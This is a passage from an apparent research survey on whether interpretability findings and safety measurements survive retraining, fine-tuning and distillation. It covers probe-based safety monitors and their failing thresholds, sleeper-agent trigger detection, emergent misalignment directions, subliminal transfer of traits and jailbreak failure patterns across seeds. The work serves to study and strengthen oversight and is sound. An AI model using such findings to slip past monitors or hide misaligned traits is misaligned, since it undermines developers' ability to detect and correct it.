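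An explanation should also specify where in the network each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions even when these locations are not settled. To settle them, researchers have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network, which a later check would need anyway.

### Features that change when the dictionary is retrained

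Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require a candidate algorithm, because they learn their features during training. Some researchers have hoped that an SAE could list all of a model's features, and that they could then check a property such as "the model will never lie" by going through the list. This assumes that there is one correct list, which is easy to test by training a second SAE on the same model with a different random seed.

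Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for several language models. Each SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction the feature adds to the reconstructed hidden state. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

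Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. The proportion of unshared features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and with nine, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still not reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the hidden states, not a list of the features a model really uses.

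Both SAEs in these experiments were trained on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and differed only in their initialization. The work described below on GPT-2 and Pythia has the same design. These experiments therefore measure how much features differ when the model stays the same, not how much they differ between training runs of a model. A developer needs to know this baseline before attributing a change to fine-tuning. If a new SAE on a fine-tuned model lacks 60 per cent of the old features, a second SAE on the old model might have lacked just as many.

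A feature that fails to reappear may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear. About 52 per cent were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in 5 per cent or fewer. Their matching rule was more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only the decoder vectors and let several features share a match.

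They then deleted features and measured how much worse the reconstructed hidden states and the model's predictions became. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less than half as often, but deleting the unstable ones still did much less damage. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details, while stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

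Unstable features still aren't safe to discard, since a feature for a rare hidden trigger would also have little effect on average.

The number of stable features depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, an L1 penalty discourages large activations, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature. The table shows some of the GPT-2 results.

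| SAE type | Features active at once | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Allowing more active features makes a TopK SAE more accurate but less stable. The L1 penalty gives by far the most stable features and the least accurate reconstruction.

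Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much sharper drop in Pythia-70M. The share of all features that had a match in both of the other SAEs they trained was 64 per cent with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128, and only 3 per cent with 256. With 256, most features had almost stopped activating, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

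Longer training increases the share of stable features, up to a point. In the SAEs with 64 active features, Lim and colleagues excluded features that matched in only one of the other two SAEs. Among the rest, the stable share rose from 15 per cent after 50 million tokens to 76 per cent after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable share levelled off at around 8 per cent.

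Changing the training objective can also help. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. Among the features that remained active, the share found in all three of their SAEs rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent. But in the SAE they used for steering, the penalty left only about 1,700 of 16,384 features active. They suspect that training a smaller dictionary would have much the same effect.

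Their starting figure was under 2 per cent, whereas Lim and colleagues found up to 64 per cent in the same layer of the same model. The two groups used different dictionary sizes, training settings and matching rules. A stability percentage therefore means little without these details, and a developer who wants to compare SAEs before and after fine-tuning should keep them the same for both.

Training several SAEs may not always be necessary to identify stable features. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a method that used only how often each feature was active. The most informative measurement was how closely a feature's decoder vector resembled its nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more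 stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

Interpretable descriptions can't replace these checks. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the resulting features scored high on interpretability, but very few were stable.

### What a claim should name

If single features are unreliable, a claim could instead be about the subspace that a group of features spans. Two SAEs, each with a pair of directions, might have no direction in common but still span the same plane, just as a map can use north and east as its axes or north-east and north-west.

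Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable features. They then built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs trained on this data nearly always recovered the other 80 features, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So a shared plane can produce unstable features, although this doesn't prove that it causes them in real models.

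The subspaces in GPT-2 are also very large. The unstable features spanned a subspace with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the hidden state's, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones. A claim that refusal depends on something within a subspace that large would probably survive retraining, but we would learn very little from it. The results on crowding are hard to reconcile with the artificial example, where the features crowded into a plane were the ones that failed to reappear.

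Another weakness of comparing directions is that two features can point the same way but be active at different times. Lim and colleagues found that matched pairs of stable features in Pythia-70M were mostly active on the same tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features also have the same causal effect. Li used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and again trained several SAEs on each fixed model.

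Li removed a feature, recorded how the model's output changed, and then did the same with the matching feature from another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. The pass rates for three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size were 12, 41 and 70 per cent. When Li shuffled the matches at random, no pairs passed.

In the setting where 12 per cent passed, 512 of the 2,560 pairs had both cosine similarities above 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose used. About 41 per cent of those failed the causal test. Counting similar directions can therefore overstate how many features do the same thing in two SAEs.

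If the second SAE in Li's experiment contained the same information in different directions, a combination of its features should reproduce the effect of the missing one. Li fitted a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features to each original feature. In each setting, this worked for at most 11 of the poorly matched pairs, which numbered between 544 and 2,048. The result may not carry over to language models, but it suggests that knowing the right subspace isn't enough to recover a feature's effect.

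A claim that someone will have to check again is therefore best stated as a causal effect, together with a procedure for producing it, such as "removing the direction found by this procedure lowers the refusal rate on these requests from 95 per cent to below 20 per cent". A second researcher can test this without deciding whether two features are the same. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found suits this kind of claim, because it is a difference between two averages and doesn't depend on a random seed once the model and prompts are fixed. The claim shouldn't say that this is the only direction with that effect, since Joad and colleagues found several.

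A single feature can still be a useful label if it reappears in several SAEs and has the same effect in each. Naming a subspace makes sense if it has few dimensions and interventions within it change the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply to this problem: an explanation needs only to predict a model's behaviour and help people control it, so it doesn't matter if other explanations would do equally well. They mention a dispute over whether one popular method works through pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The method's defenders answered, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and change what the network does.

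Some kinds of verification don't require a unique explanation. A compact proof is valid whichever explanation the verifier relies on, so the existence of a second explanation doesn't undermine it. Someone who only wants to steer a model can also use any vector that works.

The reply fails for claims that something is absent. If one SAE has no feature for deception, another SAE trained on the same model might have one, so finding nothing in a single SAE is weak evidence of absence. The reply also fails if the competing explanations give different results when people use them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) derived several circuits for the same behaviour by making different but defensible analytic choices, and found that the circuits weren't functionally interchangeable. An auditor who relied on one of them would need a reason for choosing it.

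After retraining, a developer can repeat the predictions and interventions on the new model to see whether the explanation is still useful. Showing that both models work the same way is harder, partly because even a single pair of causal models can have more than one valid alignment, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

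## Testing whether two models use the same mechanism

Researchers have usually compared two models' mechanisms by reverse-engineering one model and then looking for the same algorithm in the other. A newer method skips the reverse-engineering and tests only whether the two models could be running the same algorithm. This is difficult to test because, as the older comparisons show, models often carry out the same algorithm with different parts.

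### Different seeds

The universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits appear in every model trained in a similar way. Under weak universality, the models follow common principles, but each implements them somewhat arbitrarily.

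Researchers trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is a simple case. A network can represent each hour as a turn of 30 degrees, so that adding hours means making one turn after another. To add hours a and b, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(30° × (a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. A turn of 150 degrees per hour works equally well, because it also returns to the start only after 12 turns. Two networks could therefore use the same algorithm with different turns, and no linear map would convert one network's hidden numbers into the other's.

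Chughtai and colleagues found this kind of variation when they studied seven mathematical groups and two architectures, with four seeds each. All the networks seemed to use a generalised form of the algorithm, but the equivalent of the turn differed between seeds, even when the data and architecture were identical. They also trained 50 networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. The networks could use six building blocks and most often used two, but which ones they used and how many varied. The researchers regard this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

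Even the weak version may not hold. Wu and colleagues later built their verifier on another explanation of the same task, and many of their 100 networks did not fit that explanation. However, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that networks trained on clock-like addition converge on one solution across architectures and seeds. It suggests that the networks may share the geometric shape formed by their hidden states more than they share individual features. In the clock example, both networks arrange the hours in a circle but in different orders, so whether they use the same mechanism depends on whether the order counts as part of the mechanism.

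Some differences between models are harder to attribute to the level at which their mechanisms are described. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a model trained from one additional seed reached comparable accuracy on long-distance brackets using specialised attention in the first layer, whereas the circuit described in the paper used the second layer.

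Evidence from language models differs by scale. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares susceptibilities in four small language models with different seeds and finds that their large-scale structure is strikingly similar. It also notes a tension between seeking universality and seeking to detect meaningful differences between seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines single attention heads, warns that circuits may not survive retraining, and recommends finding a circuit consistently across several initialisations before relying on it.

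### One task across checkpoints and model sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models. Their main example was the earlier task with John and Mary, in which the model must supply the name that has appeared only once. They reverse-engineered the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and found three steps. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use this to direct attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name and suppresses the repeated one.

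They then checked whether the same steps were present at other checkpoints and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they removed the relevant heads and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. They divided this fall by the fall from removing everything that could affect that step. The ratio was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step, and it stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

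The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do the task. A developer who monitored only that head would have raised a false alarm. Tigges and colleagues avoided this by running the same tests at every checkpoint to find which heads did each job at that point.

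This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change, at least for a simple task. Other parts of the computation may have changed, since a score of 50 per cent means that other components account for half of a step's effect. The smallest of these models also lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition. Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models and did not examine fine-tuning. They think that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may give different results.

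### Comparing models without describing their algorithms

Tigges and colleagues had to know the algorithm before they could look for it elsewhere. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to remove this requirement. They call two models interpretively equivalent if the same high-level algorithm explains both. They consider two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their procedure, Congruity, compares samples:

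1. Find components that don't affect the model's performance on the task. This is easier than finding a minimal circuit.
2. Create variants of each model by altering those components. For the task with John and Mary, Sun and Toneva ran the model on a sentence with the names swapped and copied the outputs of the unimportant heads into the normal run. The variants should still follow the original algorithm.
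3. Take two variants of model A and one of model B, run them on the same inputs and record their hidden states. The distance between two sets of hidden states is the error that remains after the best linear map from one to the other, in whichever direction is worse.
4. Check whether A's two variants are closer to each other than A's first variant is to B's. Repeat this many times to get the share of cases, p_A, and then swap the models' roles to get p_B.

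The score is

Congruity = 1 − |p_A + p_B − 1|.

If the variants are indistinguishable, both shares are about 1/2 and the score is 1. If each model's variants are always closer to each other than to the other model's, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. Shares of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.3.

Congruity can be perfect even when two models are easy to tell apart, because the score is also 1 if one share is 1 and the other is 0. This happens, for example, if A's variants are always a distance of 1 apart, B's are always 10 apart, and the distance between an A variant and a B variant is always 5. Researchers should therefore report the two shares as well as the score.

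The score also depends on which alterations the researchers make, and Sun and Toneva accept that this choice determines the level at which they compare algorithms. Variants of the 30-degree clock network would all keep the 30-degree turn, so the procedure would probably distinguish them from the 150-degree network and give a score near 0. Two networks may therefore get a low score even when they use versions of the same algorithm.

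To calibrate the procedure, Sun and Toneva needed models whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two use counting to look for duplicates. They wrote them in RASP, a programming language that compiles into transformers, and trained 100 transformers of varying sizes to implement each algorithm. All 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate.

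Models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average was 0.43 between sorting models, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. This is the best evidence for the method, because the models varied greatly in size and the right answers were known. It covers one artificial task, though, and Sun and Toneva trained the variants to preserve a given algorithm.

They next tried the task with John and Mary on GPT-2 and Pythia models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. Merullo and colleagues had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models use the same circuit, and Tigges and colleagues had found a different one in Pythia. For example, certain heads in the original GPT-2 circuit hurt performance by suppressing the correct name, while heads of the same type in Pythia help by suppressing the wrong one.

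The scores matched these findings, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. The two exceptions were Pythia-160M, which was unusually similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M, which was unusually similar to GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain these exceptions, though they suggest that the heads that copy names may be subtly similar.

The comparison can't show that a shared algorithm caused the high scores. Models in one family also share training data and many design choices, which could make their hidden states similar. A stronger test would include two models from the same family that use different algorithms, or models from different families that use the same one. None of the language-model experiments compares a model with a fine-tuned copy or with a version trained from another seed, the comparisons a developer would most need.

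A third experiment shows why a score needs a baseline. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting the next token in ordinary text with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend more on grammar. The overall score doesn't show that predicting text resembles identifying parts of speech more than one sorting algorithm resembles another, even though it exceeds the average among the sorting algorithms.

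### What the theorems assume

Sun and Toneva also prove results that relate hidden states to algorithms. Let d be the distance between two models' hidden states, as in step 3. Let D be the distance between their algorithms, meaning the furthest that any implementation of one algorithm lies from the nearest implementation of the other. They make the following assumptions:

- The models' outputs differ by at most Δ on the task.
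- At every layer, a linear map that never lengthens a vector can predict the output from the hidden state, and another can predict the hidden state from the output. The errors are at most δ₁ for the first model and δ₂ for the second.
- The hidden states determine the measured part of the circuit to within ω.
- Changing the circuit by some amount changes the hidden states by at most L times that amount.

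The first theorem also requires the first model's architecture to allow at least one implementation of the second algorithm with suitable hidden states. If κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm, the theorems give

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

The first inequality limits how far apart the algorithms can be when the models' hidden states are similar. The limit is useful only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small, so it is of little use for an algorithm that networks can implement in many different ways.

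The second inequality never shows that two models use different algorithms, although it is meant to do so when their hidden states differ enough. A lemma in the same paper proves that d is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ under these assumptions. The right-hand side is therefore never above 0, which adds nothing because a distance can't be negative. The lemma holds because the assumptions make each model's hidden states predictable from its outputs, so if the outputs nearly match, the hidden states must nearly match too. This predictability is also a demanding assumption for a language model, since it means the hidden states can contain almost nothing except the answer.

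A third theorem concerns step 4 of the procedure. Suppose two implementations of A's algorithm almost never have hidden states more than κ₁ + ε apart, while implementations of different algorithms are almost never less than D − ε apart. Then A's variants will nearly always be closer to each other than to B's, and p_A will be close to 1. This argument works only if κ₁ + ε is no larger than D − ε, but the theorem omits that condition. Without it, one could choose a huge ε and "prove" that p_A is 1 even when the two models are the same and p_A should be 1/2.

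The case for Congruity therefore rests mainly on the experiments. The more important problem for safety is that the theorems assume a limit, Δ, on how much the two models' outputs differ, while a developer who wants to reuse a safety guarantee has to establish that limit.

### Carrying a guarantee over

A guarantee about one model extends to another if it has enough margin. Let s_A(x) be the amount by which model A's output clears a safety threshold on input x, and let s_B(x) be the same for model B. Suppose that for every x in a stated set,

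s_A(x) ≥ m and |s_A(x) − s_B(x)| ≤ e.

Then s_B(x) ≥ s_A(x) − e ≥ m − e. If e is smaller than m, model B also clears the threshold on every input in the set, with a margin of at least m − e. The argument doesn't depend on how either model works.

For example, suppose a developer has proved that a model refuses each request in a stated set with probability at least 0.80. If the threshold is 0.50, then m = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The developer then updates the model twice, and each update changes the refusal probability on any request in the set by at most 0.20.

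| Model | Largest possible change since certification | Lowest possible refusal probability | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified model | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After the first update | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| After the second update | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |

The guarantee still holds after the first update, but it no longer rules out harm after the second. The developer therefore has to recertify the model before relying on it, even though the second update may have been harmless. In general, recertification is due once the possible changes since the last certification add up to m or more.

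The developer could also recertify the model after the first update. If the actual margin were then 0.28, at least 0.08 would remain after the second update. Alternatively, the developer could compare the final model directly with the certified one, because the two changes may partly cancel. If the total difference were at most 0.25, the original guarantee would still hold with a margin of 0.05.

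The comparison must use the quantity that defines the property. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds its compliance score, and the certified lead is 0.30. If a single update can change each score by 0.20, it can shrink the lead by 0.40, which is enough to void the guarantee.

The bound e also has to cover every input in the set. An average difference of 0.001 over 1,000 requests could mean a difference of 1 on one request and none on the rest. An average difference is enough only if the guarantee is itself about an average. For example, if a model refuses 95 per cent of requests and an update changes its decision on at most 2 per cent of them, the new model refuses at least 93 per cent. If the 2 per cent is estimated from a sample, the new guarantee is no more certain than that estimate, even if someone had proved the 95 per cent.

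Proving a value of e is the hard part. For small networks, a developer could place the old and new models side by side and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs, much as Hadad and colleagues did for a model and its circuit. In larger models, worst-case errors grow with each layer, as they did in the crosscoder proofs, so the bound can soon exceed the margin.

A similarity score can't provide e. Congruity counts how often one distance is smaller than another, so it discards the size of the differences. The distance itself can't provide e either, because it allows any linear map that doesn't lengthen vectors, including one that reverses every sign. If model B's hidden states and output scores were the negatives of A's, the distance between them would be 0, but B would comply wherever A refused.

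The score also comes from a sample of inputs, which can easily miss rare disagreements. One of the hand-written algorithms sorts the list and checks whether the gaps between neighbouring numbers are all equal. Another sorts the list in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks whether the results are all equal. As Sun and Toneva describe them, the first would wrongly accept ten copies of the same number, while the second would reject them. The two algorithms disagree on only ten of the ten billion possible lists, so a sample of a few hundred would almost certainly contain none of those ten.

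A low score, like a changed routing matrix, doesn't show that a property has been lost. The sorting and counting models had an average score of 0.01, but they all performed the task well. A developer who gets a low score after retraining should therefore test the property itself.

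## Whether safety measurements transfer to another model

A safety guarantee carries over to a new model if its margin is larger than the difference between the two models' outputs. That difference is very hard to bound for large models, so researchers have mostly tested weaker kinds of transfer. They check whether a probe fitted to the old model still detects the same property in the new one, or whether a steering vector taken from the old model still changes the new model's behaviour in the same way. Either the probe or the steering vector can transfer without the other, and the results depend heavily on how the two models are related.

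### From a base model to its successors

Developers train a base model on a large body of general text, then fine-tune it into a chat assistant or a reasoning model. The fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and has hidden states of the same length, so an auditor can apply a probe trained on the base model to it unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether the probe still works.

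The experiment used four base models from the Qwen and Llama families, each with two successors. One successor was the developer's own chat model. DeepSeek made the other by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

Tsatsos fitted the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. One of the safe prompts is "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt left out of its training data. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher probe score than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

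Tsatsos also measured each model's safety direction, which runs from the mean hidden state on safe prompts to the mean on unsafe ones, and calculated how far the direction had rotated in the successor.

| Base model | AUC on base | Turn, distilled | AUC change, distilled | Turn, chat | AUC change, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
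| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The old probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models, even where the safety direction had turned by 35 degrees. The size of the turn didn't predict the change in accuracy.

Tsatsos warns that the 95 per cent intervals around these changes are too narrow. Each comes from eight rounds of testing, and any two rounds share six of their seven groups of training prompts, so the results aren't independent. Even the narrow interval for the distilled Math-7B model includes a loss of 0.045. The better evidence is that the results agree across all four families, and that a second test on 2,474 prompts from other sources found changes of only −0.015 to +0.053.

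Distillation also turned directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

### How a probe survives a rotation

Suppose a probe's scores on safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal spread, whose averages lie d spreads apart. The difference between one unsafe score and one safe score then has an average of d and a spread of √2, because the two variances add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

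AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. With d = 3, this gives Φ(2.12), or about 0.98.

If the direction between the two classes rotates by an angle θ while the probe stays fixed, the separation along the probe's direction becomes d cos θ. The spread of the scores doesn't change if the noise is equally large in every direction.

| Turn | Separation along the probe | AUC |
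|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

A 60-degree turn halves the separation, but the curves began so far apart that the probe still ranks 86 per cent of pairs correctly.

Real probes start with less separation between the classes. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of about 1.8, and a 35-degree turn in the safety direction would by itself lower the AUC to 0.85. The probes Tsatsos tested lost much less than that, partly because the classes were slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the base models. For example, suppose the two classes keep their separation of 3 along the old direction and gain a separation of 2.1 at right angles to it. The safety direction then turns by 35 degrees. The old probe still gives exactly the same scores as before, though a new probe would do better.

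The old probes also kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82 to 86 per cent that the angles predicted. Part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe doesn't use. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it rests on four values, and the chat models didn't show a consistent difference.

A working monitor needs a threshold as well as a stable AUC. Adding 2 to every score would leave the AUC unchanged but push many more prompts over the threshold. In the second test, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled ones. Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. A threshold that caught 90 per cent of unsafe XSTest prompts in the base models caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in the second set.

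Part of what transferred was probably the ability to detect alarming language. On XSTest, the probes clearly outperformed a text-only classifier, which had an AUC of 0.73. On the second set, the text-only classifier scored 0.64 and the weakest probe only 0.67.

Harmful fine-tuning is a harder test of transfer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applies a probe from a clean model to the same model after harmful fine-tuning, using both the original threshold and a recalibrated one. The results suggest that the probe's decision rule can be partly recovered on new prompts in one attacked model.

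Probes can also keep working through a long stretch of a single training run. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tests probes that forecast a model's benchmark performance, which is not a safety property. On the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, a probe fitted at step 400,000 had an AUC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later. A probe fitted at the final checkpoint had an AUC of 0.79.

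### Misalignment directions in models with the same base

Tsatsos measured only readings. Evidence on causal effects comes from models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If emergent misalignment always worked through the same direction, an auditor could find that direction once and use it to detect or remove the problem in every affected model.

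Soligo and colleagues argued that models misaligned by different datasets share a misalignment direction. They extracted directions from such models and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. That is high for vectors with thousands of coordinates, but when two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, removing the component of one that lies along the other still leaves 60 per cent of its length.

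*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that the agreement between models' directions depends on the format of the training data. Models trained on requests for advice or on general chat had similar directions. The similarity between these directions and those of models trained on code was low, and sometimes negative, at every layer.

The same paper also tests whether removing a direction taken from one version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct reduces misalignment in another version. Removing the direction from a version trained on insecure code significantly increased misalignment in a version trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical version's own direction reduced it.

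*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines attention heads in three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tune. When activations at those locations were copied from one fine-tune into another, they partly substituted for the originals. So the mechanism is partly shared, at least among these three fine-tunes of one small model.

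Safety measurements still seem to transfer better between models that share a base model. Tsatsos cites an Anthropic experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger worked well across models with different hidden goals when they shared a base model, but not across different base models.

### Traits passed on in distillation

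Distillation can also transfer the property itself. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. A researcher gives a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and asks it to continue sequences of numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes a student on those numbers and asks it about animals. If the effect occurs, the student prefers cats too.

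Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, explained it by a shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait changes those weights by Δ. Let J be the table showing how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

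ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or not at all, even though the numbers are unrelated to cats. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the overlap can have either sign. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single training step.

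Until recently, the experiments all seemed to show that the teacher and student models had to share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026) still treated this requirement as a fact to explain, and proposed that the student learns a steering vector that makes it behave like the teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared starting point isn't necessary. They trained students on filtered number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how far those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

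| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically detectable in every row but far weaker between unrelated models. The strongest cases across Pythia models often required training the student for so long that it became worse at predicting text.

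Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage under another training method, in which the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed even between models with different initial weights, data order and training text. Developers increasingly use this kind of distillation. The transfer is also easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left the names out of a version that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, transfer fell sharply.

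They also weakened the case for the steering-vector explanation. Transfer was strongest where the teacher's steering vector worked well in the student, but they could no longer detect this link after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference.

Most of these experiments used small base models and harmless preferences for animals, so they don't show how easily deception would spread. But they do show that a developer can't certify a student as free of its teacher's traits just because the training data look clean and the two models started from different weights.

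### From one seed to another

A probe or steering vector built for one model generally won't work on a model retrained from scratch, and the new model may not behave the same way. Few studies have retrained a model with several seeds and compared its safety behaviour, and most of those changed the seed only in a late stage of training.

Even changing the random seed late in training can change a model's test results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trains five copies of each model on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a 151-million-parameter Turkish model, three versions trained with the same recipe but different seeds failed a test of the model's identity 46, 30 and 59 times.

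In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating pretraining, the long first stage that produces the base model, would leave a model with the same weaknesses. They know of no earlier study that tested this. For each of 25 sets of pretraining data, they took three existing billion-parameter base models that differed only in their seed. From each base model they made two safety-trained models, using the same training examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

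For every prompt, they calculated how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between models. They corrected the correlations for the noise from using only 20 replies.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Same attack template works best |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 | 67% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | not given |

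The set of prompts that worked changed much more with a new pretraining run than with new safety training. Changing the data as well as the pretraining run made little further difference. The pattern of failures on 50 random prompts was usually enough to tell which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from.

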